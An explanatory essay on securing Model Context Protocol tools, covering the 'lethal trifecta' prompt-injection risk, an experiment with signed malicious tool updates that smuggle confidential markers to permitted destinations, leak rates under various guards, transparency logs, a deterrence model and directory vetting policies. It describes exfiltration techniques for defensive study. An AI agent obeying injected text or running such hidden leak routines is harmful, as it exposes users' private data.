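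Tools with accurate hints can also be unsafe in combination. The Model Context Protocol blog cites the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted text and can communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of that text may be able to trick the model into sending the private data out. The three capabilities can come from tools on different servers, each with an accurate hint. The blog gives the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has.

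### An experiment with honestly signed, dishonest tools

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested what happens when the publisher is the attacker. They signed not just the metadata but the full manifest, code and dependencies of each release. The host pinned the publisher's key and verified every update, so the link from definition to code was as strong as signing could make it.

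The experiment used five purpose-built MCP servers, for documents, databases, web pages, code checking and mail. Each had a clean release and a set of updates containing hidden code, 52 updates in all. Every update had a valid signature and did its advertised job. The most instructive ones hid confidential material in a request the tool was permitted to send.

The tools worked on an invented user's home directory, which held personnel, board, finance and public documents. Every protected item contained a random marker, new for each trial. A program outside the system under test monitored each destination and counted a leak when a marker reached one not cleared for that item.

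One comparison used a session of six calls in which an agent summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to an outside text-recognition service that was allowed to see finance documents, and posted a summary of a press release. Besides the signature check, the team tried MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source guard from Meta that uses controls in the Linux kernel to restrict which files a tool can open and which destinations it can contact. The table gives the number of trials with a leak. For Meta's guard, it covers the two strictest settings, which had the same results.

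| Tool | Signature and pinned key | Meta's guard | The researchers' own defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sends data to a destination not on the list | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Hides data in a request to a permitted destination | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first column of results is unsurprising, since a signature over malicious code verifies as readily as one over good code. The XZ backdoor of 2024, hidden code in releases that a maintainer had signed, had already shown this outside the laboratory. The guard's results are more informative. It blocked every attempt to reach an unlisted address, as designed, but missed the leak to the permitted destination in every trial. The same leak got through in all seven of the guard's configurations. Aun and colleagues do not call this a flaw in Meta's software. The guard controls where a process may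 send data, and it was never presented as a way to track which documents the data came from.

They then ran a larger set of 51 attack cases three times each, 153 runs for every form of protection.

| Protection | Attack runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| The same, with confidentiality labels on each reply | 108 of 153 (70.6%) |
| Labels, plus restricted files and destinations | 51 of 153 (33.3%) |
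| Labels, restrictions and a new process for every call | 15 of 153 (9.8%) |
| The researchers' own defence | 0 of 153 |

The tools caused 108 of the 114 leaks in the top row, and in the other six the agent forwarded protected text on its own. Each lower row adds a restriction on what the tool can do, and the number of leaks falls. Every release has a valid signature, so little of the protection came from knowing the publisher.

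The team also had a language model write variants of a malicious note-reading tool, and kept the 91 of 189 attempts that behaved like the clean tool and leaked data when nothing stopped them. A list of permitted destinations blocked all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's address and none of the 20 that sent it to an allowed one. This split matters more than the overall block rate of 78%, which depends entirely on how many variants of each type the team happened to generate.

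Inspecting the code beforehand didn't work well either. After the researchers obfuscated the 52 malicious releases, a code scan flagged one, and a trial run of three calls with decoy data flagged 28. So even signed code that is available in full may not reveal what it will do later.

### Hidden code with nothing to hide

The defence in the last column, germline execution, controls which data each run of the code can see rather than recognising bad code.

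When the user installs a tool, the host verifies the signature and starts the program in a sealed process that never receives user data. For each call, the system makes fresh copies of this process and throws them away afterwards. Every document has labels and every destination has clearances. A document *x* may go to a destination *d* only if the clearances of *d* include all the labels of *x*, written ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*).

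Suppose a call involves an invoice, labelled finance, and a salary sheet, labelled HR. The text-recognition service is cleared for finance only, while the agent may see both. The system makes two copies of the tool. The first can reach the service, but it holds only the invoice and the name of the salary sheet, not the sheet's contents. The second holds both documents and returns its result to the agent, but nothing it tries to send to the service leaves the machine. If the tool contains a hidden routine, it runs in both copies, but neither copy can send the salary sheet's contents to the service.

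Aun and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the requests reaching a destination *d* are a function of five things:

```
requests to d = F( public details of the call,
                   documents d may see,
                   saved state d may see,
                   a fixed clock and random seed,
                   replies d may see )
```

The inputs include no document outside *d*'s clearance, so the requests cannot depend on one, whatever the code does. The proof holds for every signed release, including future ones. It assumes that the Linux kernel, the program that relays requests and the labels are all sound, and it does not cover signals that a tool might send through the timing of its requests.

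The protection adds little delay for tools on the user's machine. A call that needs a single copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The team also made 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers and got the same output as without protection, apart from the time reported by a clock tool. Median delays on those servers rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, which a user waiting for a language model would hardly notice.

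### How much the experiment can bear

Three trials per cell are few, but repeating the same scripted program more often would probably have changed little. The variety of the attacks matters more. The 153 runs cover 51 cases, and the defence's designers wrote all of them. They also generated the other 91 variants, and concede that this collection is not an independent benchmark and doesn't show how common such code is. A zero in their tables means that the checker found no marker at a forbidden destination. Outside attackers with time to study the system would be a harder test. So far, the proof supports the defence better than the runs do.

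The comparison with Meta's guard is also limited, because only the leak to the permitted destination ran in matching form under every system. Another hidden routine leaked in every trial under the guard, but the version for the other systems sent nothing in that session, so those results can't be compared.

Germline execution protects against disclosure of confidential data but not against damage. If a tool has permission to contact a database, germline execution does not stop it from sending a command to delete everything there, as long as the command contains no confidential data. The experiment therefore does not test the most obvious kind of false safety hint, a "read-only" label on a tool that deletes data, and Aun and colleagues leave such commands to other controls.

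The defence is also weaker for remote tools, because a host can't make clean copies of a program on somebody else's machine. The defence instead treats any reply from a remote server as possibly containing everything the server was ever allowed to see. In a small test with a well-behaved remote tool, this caution blocked all three public posts that the user wanted, whereas a looser labelling blocked one.

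### Limits in place of labels

People who accept this argument conclude that guarantees should come from limits enforced by something other than the tool. The maintainers of the hints agree with much of this on the Model Context Protocol blog. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data to use network controls or sandboxing, which means running a program where it can access only what it has been given. They also distinguish hints from contracts. If a label is useful only when it is true, they consider it a contract that belongs in the layer that authorises, carries or runs the call.

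In the terms of the 1990 logic, enforcement removes Larkfield from the jurisdiction premise. If a sandbox gives `search_notes` read access to one folder and no other access, then "this tool cannot change my files" is true whatever Larkfield believes or signs. For that statement, the host now has to trust the sandbox's maker instead of Larkfield. This is an improvement because one sandbox can serve for every tool, and a host's developers can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine thousands of publishers.

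The host's controls protect the user less when the tool runs elsewhere. Larkfield's customers keep their notes on Larkfield's servers, which the host's sandbox cannot reach. The host can ask for a read-only access token, which is a strong control against another company's tool that searches Larkfield notes, because Larkfield's servers would refuse its attempts to write. The token does not constrain Larkfield itself, which both issues it and decides whether to respect it. When a remote service holds the user's data, the host can limit what it sends to the service and what the agent does with the reply. For everything else, the host has to rely on the publisher's word or on someone who has checked what the service does.

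### Limits don't choose the tool

Even if supporters of signing accept every step of this argument, they can reply that a limit restricts a tool the host has already let in, but doesn't help the host decide whether to let it in.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposed extension to MCP, describes a gap in the protocol. TLS confirms that the host has reached the address it asked for, and OAuth determines what the user may do at the server. Neither determines whether the host may use the server as a source of tools, or limits how sensitive the data the agent sends it can be. Because a typical host shows the model every tool a server lists, admitting a server also admits any tools it adds later.

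Someone also has to write the limits that are enforced. In the experiment, the leak that Meta's guard missed went to a text-recognition service that the researchers had put on the list of permitted destinations. Germline execution restricted that service to finance documents, but a person had to write the policy that cleared it to receive them, and nothing restricted what the service did with the invoices it received. To decide that it should get invoices, one has to know who runs it and have some reason to trust them.

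Enforcement in the researchers' own system relies heavily on identity. Germline execution begins by verifying the publisher's signature. If it detects a tool sending different requests depending on documents that the destination is not allowed to see, it records the evidence against the hash of that exact release. The hash is needed to tie the evidence to a particular release, and the signature is needed to tie that release to a publisher.

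A user who wants to search her notes has to let some tool read them, and the host still has to choose which one, even with sandboxing and signatures. A sandbox would contain Larkfield's tool and a swindler's equally well. A signature would let the host tell the two apart, but it wouldn't show which one is the swindler's.

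## The case for relying on an accountable publisher

A signature may give Larkfield a reason to be honest, though it doesn't prove that Larkfield is. Once the company has signed `readOnlyHint: true`, a false hint is a false statement under its own name, which customers, directories and possibly courts can hold against it. A host that relies on the hint for this reason assumes that a lie would do Larkfield more harm than good. A careless publisher can still get a hint wrong, but signing gives it a reason to check. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* appeals to this idea when it describes the official MCP server catalogue's checks on publishers' names as "providing trust and accountability".

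### The Authenticode precedent

Microsoft made the same argument in 1996 for Authenticode, the signing system it introduced with Internet Explorer 3. Web pages could by then load ActiveX controls, small programs that ran on the visitor's computer with all of the visitor's permissions. Someone who bought software in a shop saw the maker's name on the box, and the shrink-wrap showed that nobody had opened it. Authenticode was meant to give downloads these assurances by checking the signature on a control and showing the user the publisher's name before the control ran.

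Microsoft's case for signed controls rested on who could get a certificate and what they promised in return, not on a claim that a signed control was safe. Applicants had to prove their identity and pledge not to distribute software that they knew, or should have known, would harm a user's computer. Commercial publishers also had to show that they were financially sound. Java, the main rival technology, ran downloaded programs in a sandbox instead, so the dispute over whether to restrict programs or hold their publishers accountable is about thirty years old.

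The shop analogy is weaker for agents' tools. A boxed program stays the same after the sale, while Larkfield can change the program behind `search_notes` every day. Authenticode also showed a person the publisher's name and let them decide, whereas a read-only hint is mainly used to let a tool run without asking anyone.

### What a signed hint proves to other people

A signature provides non-repudiation, meaning the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed. A directory or a judge can check Larkfield's signed definition without trusting the customer who saved it, because the customer could not have forged the signature. An ordinary encrypted web connection does not provide non-repudiation. Both ends of a TLS connection share the secret keys that protect their traffic, so a customer could fabricate a record of Larkfield's reply.

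Larkfield can still claim that somebody stole the key. A dishonest company could even leak its own key after signing to make the claim believable. A directory could settle such disputes, which mathematics can't, by holding publishers responsible for everything signed before they reported a theft, provided that an outside party recorded when each signature was made.

The signature also doesn't prove that the hint was false. To show that, the customer needs evidence that `search_notes` changed something, and if the tool runs on Larkfield's servers, Larkfield keeps the logs. Local tools are easier to investigate. Aun and colleagues built a system in which a detected leak can produce a "witness", a record that lets an outsider re-run the signed release and check that its requests change depending on documents that should not reach the destination. They prove that a tool with a verified witness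 did leak, as long as the tool behaves identically when re-run. But the method covers leaks, not deletions, and it requires the tool's code.

Larkfield could also reply that it never promised anything, since an annotation is only a hint. A contract can solve this problem, and some directories now have one.

### Two definitions with one version number

A signature on a deceptive tool definition is useful evidence only to someone who has a copy of that definition. Larkfield could sign two definitions of `search_notes`, both numbered 1.1.0, then send the harmless one to reviewers and most customers and the poisoned one to a single law firm. Both signatures would verify. The law firm would have no other copy to compare with its own, and the reviewers would never see the text that would have alarmed them.

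A transparency log addresses this. Its operator keeps a public list of signed definitions that only ever grows. The operator hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one value, the root, remains. In outline, for four entries, where H is the hash function:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)    h2 = H(entry 2)    h3 = H(entry 3)    h4 = H(entry 4)
left = H(h1, h2)                      right = H(h3, h4)
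root = H(left, right)
```

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the host `h4` and `left`. The host hashes its own copy of the definition to get `h3`, computes `right` and then the root, and compares that root with the published one. For a log with a million entries, a proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar short proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so an operator who had edited or deleted an old entry could not produce this proof.

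If hosts refuse any definition without such a proof, Larkfield has to log the poisoned text before the law firm's host will accept it. The log then contains two different entries for version 1.1.0, and anyone monitoring the log for Larkfield's name can ask why.

Someone has to monitor the log. Browsers such as Chrome already require logging for web certificates, which shows that the mechanism works at a large scale. The owner of a web address is the natural monitor for those certificates, because she knows which ones she requested and will recognise a forgery at once. With tool definitions, the publisher is the party being checked, so a directory, a customer or a security company has to monitor the log and judge the text. The log should therefore hold whole definitions rather than only hashes. Some servers will have legitimate reasons to vary their definitions, such as offering administrators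 more tools, but a publisher that logs hundreds of variants makes monitoring much harder.

The operator could also cheat by keeping one log for the watchers and another for the law firm. The usual remedy is to have independent witnesses countersign each root, so that the operator would need their help to keep a second log. A log of tool definitions also will not reveal a change in the tools' code.

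### When cheating pays

How well any of this deters a dishonest publisher depends on what the publisher stands to gain and lose. In a simple model, cheating pays when

```
g × T  >  p × (R + V)
```

Here *g* is the gain per day from the harmful tool, *T* is the number of days the tool stays in use after turning harmful, and *p* is the chance that somebody catches and identifies the publisher. *R* is the cost of setting up a new identity, and *V* is the future business that the publisher loses when it loses the old one. The left side is the total gain, and the right side is the expected loss. The numbers below are invented.

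| Publisher | g | T | p | R | V | Gain | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, tool in use for 20 days | 500 | 20 | 0.5 | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,150 | Yes |
| Established, tool in use for 5 days | 500 | 5 | 0.5 | 300 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 5,150 | No |
| Throwaway, tool in use for 20 days | 500 | 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 10,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Throwaway, tool in use for 5 days | 500 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 2,500 | 10 | Yes |

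The established publisher breaks even after 10.3 days, so its honesty depends on how quickly others react. The throwaway publisher breaks even after about 29 minutes. If detection were certain, its expected loss would double to 20, which it would earn back within an hour.

The measures that people propose for MCP act on different terms of the condition:

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
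|---|---|---|
| Signature on the definition | Raises *p*, because a publisher that somebody catches cannot blame a gateway for the text | *g*, *T*, *V* and *R*, since a new key pair costs nothing |
| Identity check | Raises *R*, and also *p* if the check leads to a person or company that others can find | *g*, *T* and *V* |
| Transparency log | Raises *p* for a publisher that shows different users different definitions | *g*, *R* and *V*, and also *T* unless a watcher acts |
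| Revocation | Shortens *T* | *g*, *p*, *R* and *V* |
| Sandbox or narrow permissions | Lowers *g* | *T*, *p*, *R* and *V* |

Signing matters most for publishers with something to lose. If the established publisher could usually blame somebody else without signatures, so that *p* was 0.05, its expected loss would be 515, and even the five-day fraud would be profitable. A stricter identity check deters the throwaway publisher far more than signing does. Raising *R* from 20 to 3,000 would lift its expected loss from 10 to 1,500, and cheating would be profitable only if the tool stayed in use for more than three days.

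A publisher builds up *V* by doing business under one name, and none of these measures creates it. A signing key helps hosts recognise that name over the years. A directory can add to *V* by bringing in customers the publisher would lose if it were delisted.

The condition leaves several things out. A thief who signs with Larkfield's key loses neither *R* nor *V*, because both losses fall on Larkfield, and the better the company's reputation, the more its key is worth stealing. The gain also doesn't always build up day by day. A tool that copies a password file yields most of its gain in the first hour, so cutting *T* from 20 days to 5 achieves little. Legal penalties would add to the right-hand side, but only for a publisher within reach of a court.

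*V* can also fall to zero when a company is about to close, because it has no future business to protect. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that players who choose when to leave may cheat just before they go.

### The price of cheap names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens to cooperation when people can get new identities for free. One of their examples is the auction site eBay, which let users change their names but transferred existing comments about them to the new name. A user with a bad record could still escape it by registering again with a new email address.

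In their model, a large population of players meets at random in pairs. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the victim with −1. In every period a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what an identifier has done before, but not who is behind it.

If players cannot change identifiers, they can sustain almost complete cooperation with a simple rule, which is to cooperate with everyone except a player who broke the rule in the previous period. The rule fails if players can freely change identifiers, because a player who cheats can return under a new name and others will cooperate with them as a newcomer.

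Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is allowed to cheat in return, at least some of the time. An established player then hesitates to cheat other established players, since changing names would mean paying the dues again. Honest newcomers bear part of the cost. In a large population with few mistakes, the average payoff per period falls from 1 to:

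```
1 − α / (2 − α)
```

If a tenth of the players leave in each period, that is about 0.947, a loss of roughly 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium can do substantially better. As long as names are free, honest newcomers must accept some distrust.

A host could impose similar dues by ignoring a new publisher's read-only hint and asking the user before each call until the publisher has a track record. To do this, it could apply MCP's pessimistic defaults to an unknown publisher's hints as well as to missing ones. These dues would be more wasteful than those in the model, where established players gain part of what newcomers lose, because nobody gains from an extra confirmation prompt.

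An entry fee raises *R* directly, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats can shut out poorer honest players. They also mention a bond, a deposit the player forfeits if a central authority finds misconduct. They see it as an advantage that plain fees need no such authority, since many people on the internet would distrust one. A tool directory is already such an authority, so a bond looks more practical here than in their setting.

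They propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one per community, using a kind of signature that hides from it which identifier it has certified. Other players distrust anyone with an ordinary, replaceable identifier, and nearly full cooperation returns. The scheme requires every participant to have one true identity. This is a problem for tools, because a publisher may be a company, and a swindler can found another company.

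The model's stakes are also modest. A cheat gains one extra unit per meeting, so moderate dues deter cheating. If a tool had access to a firm's whole archive, a single betrayal could be worth far more than any dues a newcomer would accept.

### Who holds publishers to account today

Gaire and colleagues argue that the lack of central accountability makes MCP's other weaknesses worse, because many vendors leave server security to integrators or end users. Several tool catalogues now fill part of this gap.

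The official MCP registry, which is still in preview, checks that publishers control the names they use. A publisher who logs in with GitHub, the code-hosting site, can use names that begin with `io.github.` followed by the account name. To publish under an organisation's GitHub name, the publisher must be an owner of the organisation; ordinary membership is no longer enough. A company can instead use its domain name by putting a public key in the domain's DNS record or in a file on its website, then logging in with the matching private key.

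These checks show that whoever controls the account or the address published the entry. They do not establish a legal name, and *R* is no more than the price of a domain, or zero for a GitHub account. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its data. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises readers to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and broken servers, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol's terms for the registry bar data submitted with the intent to mislead, which would cover a deliberate lie but not an honest mistake.

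The registry does preserve evidence. A publisher can't edit a published version's metadata or, currently, delete its server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark it "deleted" and leave the entry readable. The registry resembles a transparency log without the proofs, so readers have to trust the maintainers, who may erase an entry in extreme cases. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* also allows other catalogues to add user ratings, download counts and scan results, which would help a host estimate *V*.

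Hints have more direct consequences in Anthropic's directory for Claude, where Anthropic uses them to set permissions. A read-only tool can run without a confirmation for each call, while a destructive one always needs confirmation. Every tool must have a title and the applicable hint, and its description must match what it does. Reviewers reject a tool that can both read and write, even if its description explains the difference, so that each tool can have one accurate label.

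By submitting a tool, the developer also warrants to Anthropic that the information it provides is accurate and up to date, and agrees to cover claims that arise from the software. This partly answers the objection that a hint is not a guarantee. However, the warranty is to Anthropic, not to the customer whose notes have disappeared. Anthropic's main sanction is to remove the tool from the directory, which it may do at any time and for any reason, but it has no duty to monitor.

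A new server undergoes an automatic scan before listing and appears by default as a "Community" connector. If a server seems highly useful, Anthropic may select it for "Verified" review, in which staff test each tool. Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit", and the label reflects the tools at the time of the review. Developers can change tools on their live servers without resubmitting them. Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* adds that no re-review is scheduled, although the company's policy provides for ongoing reviews and it may test a tool at any time. A publisher could therefore pass with an accurate label and turn harmful the next day. Listing is free. Developers must verify that they control the addresses they use and supply verified contact details, but the directory does not ask for DNS proof. *R* is therefore low, and most of the deterrent has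 to come from the customers a publisher would lose.

ChatGPT has accepted apps from outside developers since December 2025, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI now rejects a submission unless the developer has verified the individual or business identity named on the listing. Verifying identity probably does more for *R* and *p* than verifying control of a web address. OpenAI also requires correct annotations, and lists wrong or missing ones as a common cause of rejection.

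Developers' posts on the company's forum suggest that reviewers enforce both rules. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection for annotations that did not seem to match the tool's behaviour and a developer name that did not match the verified one. The reviewer asked for every hint to be explicitly true or false, with a justification based on what the tool does.

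OpenAI also appears to fix the text of a listing after review. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez reports that an edited description did not appear in ChatGPT, and a reply explains that the directory stores published metadata as a reviewed snapshot. This is hash pinning on behalf of every user. It has the usual gap, which a post in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* points out, that calls still go to the developer's live server. Forum posts are weaker evidence than published rules, and the practice may change.

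| | Official MCP registry | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Control of a GitHub account or web address | Verified contact details, no DNS proof | Verified individual or business identity |
| Rule on hints | None among its grounds for removal | Required, and must be accurate | Required, and must be accurate |
| Changed tool definition after listing | Live server can change it | Takes effect at the next connection | Listing keeps the reviewed text |
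| Sanction | Removal for malware, spam and similar abuse | Removal at Anthropic's discretion | Rejection at review |

Other catalogues tie a tool to its origin in different ways. Docker (2025), which distributes software in isolated packages called containers, links every MCP server it builds to an exact version of its source code, so that an investigator can find the code responsible for a fault. Aun and colleagues mention signed catalogues of agent skills, packages of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

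Microsoft has applied the Authenticode argument to MCP. When it announced Windows support for the protocol in May 2025, it said that servers in the Windows registry would need code signatures, to establish where they came from and make revocation possible. It also said that servers would not be allowed to change their tool definitions while running.

### What a host must know before it trusts a server

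The specification gives no test for a "trusted" server, but the deterrence condition suggests what one would include. For example, a host might have to decide whether to let `search_notes` run without confirmation.

It would first need to know who is accountable for the hint, and to learn this from a source other than the server. A draft at the IETF, the internet standards body, shows why. It proposes a way for agents to discover MCP servers in which each server declares its own "trust class" in a manifest, and signing the manifest is optional. A dishonest operator could declare any class and sign the manifest with their own key.

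The host would also need some idea of what the publisher would lose by lying, such as how long its key has been in use and whether a directory would drop it. It would need to know whether anyone is checking the tool's behaviour, how soon it would hear that trust had been withdrawn, and what the tool can reach. The same reputation might be enough for a folder of meeting notes but not for a law firm's files, which are worth more to a dishonest publisher and so raise *g*. A publisher is therefore trusted for a particular hint and a particular job, and the host should review that judgement when either changes.

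The Model Context Protocol blog contrasts a business that runs its own servers behind a login with a person who installs a random server from the internet. The business employs the people who wrote the tools and can usually find out what each tool does, so it can base its policy on hints from its own servers. According to the blog, hints are informational at best for the person installing a random server.

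Stacklok, a software vendor, proposes letting a host automatically approve read-only tools from "registry-verified" servers and apply the pessimistic defaults to the rest. That is reasonable if the registry's operator has tested the tools and will remove a publisher that lies. It would be a mistake with a registry that checks only names, because the host would skip the user's confirmation just because the publisher had registered a domain.

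## The case for signing test results instead of claims

Directory staff who run a tool before listing it learn how it behaved, which checking the publisher's name cannot show. On a fourth view of signing's value, they or another tester should sign the results. Larkfield's read-only hint is a promise about every future call to `search_notes`. A tester would sign a much narrower statement: "I ran this test on this exact release and saw this."

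In the terms of the 1990 logic, the host still needs a jurisdiction premise, but a more plausible one. It has to accept the tester as an authority on what the tester observed, instead of accepting Larkfield as an authority on its own product. How well "it changed nothing in the test" supports "it changes nothing" depends on the quality of the test, which outsiders can examine. They can also repeat the test on the same bytes, so a tester who invents results risks being caught.

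### A test report for `search_notes`

The open-source project in-toto publishes a general format for signed statements about software. Its *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a type, a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject lists the files the statement is about, each with its hash. The predicate type identifies the kind of statement, and the predicate holds the details. For test results, the documentation on pkg.go.dev lists an overall result, the test configuration, a link, and the names of the tests that passed, failed or led to a warning.

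The subject has to be something the tester can hash, which Larkfield's hosted service doesn't offer. Suppose, then, that the company also distributes version 1.1.0 of its server as a package that customers run on their own computers, over a folder of notes. Coldharbour, an invented testing firm, installs the package in a sandbox with 2,000 decoy notes, runs 500 searches and compares every file before and after. With the hashes and type names shortened, its statement might look like this:

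```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "larkfield-notes-1.1.0",
      "digest": { "sha256": "5c1e...a94b" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "in-toto test-result v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "WARNED",
    "configuration": [
      { "name": "readonly-suite-7",
        "digest": { "sha256": "e07d...13f2" } }
    ],
    "passedTests": ["notes-unchanged", "no-network-traffic"],
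    "warnedTests": ["writes-query-log"],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The warning is about the log of queries, which made it unclear whether `search_notes` counts as read-only. A true-or-false hint can't include that detail, but the report does, so the host's developer can decide whether the log matters.

The statement doesn't include the signer or the date. The signature belongs in an outer envelope, but the test-result type has no date field, so Coldharbour has to supply the date another way, perhaps through a transparency log that timestamps each entry. The in-toto type for vulnerability reports does include the scan time, according to Xygeni's *attestation format*.

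Before starting the server, the host hashes the package on the user's disk and looks for a statement with the same hash. It verifies the signature with a Coldharbour key that it obtained separately. It also has to know what `readonly-suite-7` tests, or "PASSED" is meaningless. Renaming the package makes no difference, since in-toto matches subjects by hash alone. If a statement lists several hashes, one match is enough, so the host should ignore any hash made with a broken algorithm. Otherwise a publisher could prepare a harmless and a harmful package that share the weak hash, and submit only the harmless one for testing.

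A good test also has to give the tool a chance to misbehave. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes such a procedure for agent skills, which start as "UNVERIFIED". The operator runs the skill with AI agents that keep proposing destructive actions. One agent, the "cleaner", proposes deleting old files, while another proposes marking records as audited. The skill becomes "TESTED" only if the log meets a formal correctness rule in every round. The status is tied to the hash of the tested version, so any change to the skill cancels it.

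### How a package was made and what it did

A build attestation describes how a package was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing the steps between source code and finished software, defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how software was produced. For Larkfield's package, a build service might sign a statement that it compiled the package with this hash from a particular version of the source code. If a thief built a package on his own laptop and uploaded it, the statement would be missing or wrong.

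If Larkfield's own source code contained a routine that deletes notes, the build service would still compile it and sign an accurate attestation. Harmful packages have shipped with valid attestations. SLSA also has a format for independent checks of a build, but these wouldn't catch the routine either, because the verifier confirms only the security level of the build.

*Software Supply Chain Attribute Integrity (SCAI)* (2022) made this objection to the formats of its day, which captured nothing about the behaviour of the resulting software, and proposed a new format to capture it. Both SCAI and test results are now among in-toto's vetted types, according to Attested Delivery's *Production Readiness Attestation Gates*.

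The two kinds of attestation work well together because they can refer to the same hash. The build attestation links the package to source code that a reviewer can read, and the test attestation records what the same package did in a sandbox.

### Four proposals and what they establish

Four proposals from 2026 each address part of this problem, but none produces a report like Coldharbour's. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares what a skill declares with what its code can do. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, a signer vouches for a server. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a tool still replies as it did when the host admitted it. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) checks which program is running on the provider's machine just before a call.

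| Proposal | Establishes who runs the server? | Establishes what code is running? | Establishes behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | No | No, only what code is in the package | Partly, by reading the code |
| *Attested Tool-Server Admission* | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Partly, from the tool's replies |
| Ding and colleagues | No, it relies on the existing login | Yes, if the hardware evidence is sound | No |

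### Comparing declared and actual capabilities

Wu and colleagues use a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, writing files and sending data over the network. For each skill, they extract the set *D* of capabilities that its description declares and the set *A* that its code and instructions contain. Two differences then matter:

```
undeclared = A \ D     (present but not declared)
unused     = D \ A     (declared but not present)
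```

If Larkfield's tool were a skill, *D* might be {read files} and *A* might be {read files, write files}, with writing included because of the query log. Writing files would then be undeclared. Ordinary program analysis finds the capabilities in the code, and a language model finds those in the text. Nobody runs the skill or signs the result, but a tester could sign such a comparison for a particular release.

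Wu and colleagues found that 80.0% of 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry had at least one mismatch that fitted their categories. An automatic classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight rather than malice. The researchers leave a comparison with MCP servers to future work.

They also used the method to detect malicious skills. In a test set of 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills, it found 93% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. But the team had generated 360 of the malicious skills itself, following other researchers' published methods. The method found only 28 of the other 44, which were real-world samples. Malicious skills are also rarer in real registries than in this test set. If one skill in a hundred were malicious, about seven in ten flagged skills would be harmless, even if the method kept its overall rates of 93%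 and 2.2%.

Two of the method's limits matter particularly for signed results. The method records that a skill sends data out but not where, so a call to Larkfield's own service looks the same as a call to an attacker's. And because the language model's output varies between runs, two honest testers could sign different findings about the same bytes.

### Vouching for a server

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, each server publishes a signed document stating its identity, version and the sensitivity level of the data it may handle. The host verifies the signature against a fixed list of signers, then allows calls only to tools the operator has approved for that server.

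Each entry in the list of signers also states which levels that signer may vouch for. A server with a valid signature still fails if the signer lacks authority for its level. This rule implements the jurisdiction premise in software. A host could treat testers the same way, for example by accepting Coldharbour's results on changes to files but not on data leaks.

A language model attacked the gate with 27,025 different deceptive tool names and 14,378 different forged documents, and the gate refused them all. This is reassuring about the code but not surprising, because the gate accepts only exact names and valid signatures. An earlier round of attacks was more informative because it revealed that the gate also accepted valid documents from the wrong web address, a flaw the developer then fixed.

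The document has an optional `verification` field, which can contain the word "tested", but it has no place for the test or for a hash of the tested code. The paper acknowledges this limit, noting that an admitted server could later turn a read-only tool into one that modifies data and still pass the identity check. The design includes a schema and test cases so that MCP could adopt it. Its status is unclear because the acknowledgements cite a companion proposal, number 2809 in MCP's own repository, while the list of future work describes the extension as not yet submitted.

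### Asking a tool the same questions again

ProbeID does run the tool. When the host admits a tool, it sends up to 512 valid inputs and stores the replies as a reference. Later it picks a secret random sample of *m* of these inputs, sends them again, and averages the differences:

```
distance = (1/m) × Σ d(reply now, stored reply)
```

Before comparing replies, the host removes fields that always change, such as timestamps. The distance *d* then runs from 0 for identical replies to 1 for completely different ones. The host refuses a tool if *d* is too large. If several tools are presented as the right one, it picks the closest, or none if the two closest are nearly tied.

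How many probes the host needs depends mostly on how different the impostors are. Suppose that there are *N* candidates, including the right one, and that every wrong one has an expected distance at least γ greater than the right one's. Chen and colleagues prove that the host picks correctly with probability at least 1 − δ if the probes are random and independent and

```
m  >  (2 / γ²) × ln(2N / δ)
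```

With nine candidates, a 5% chance of error and γ = 0.5, the host needs 48 probes. With γ = 0.1, it needs 1,178 probes, which is more than the whole reference contains.

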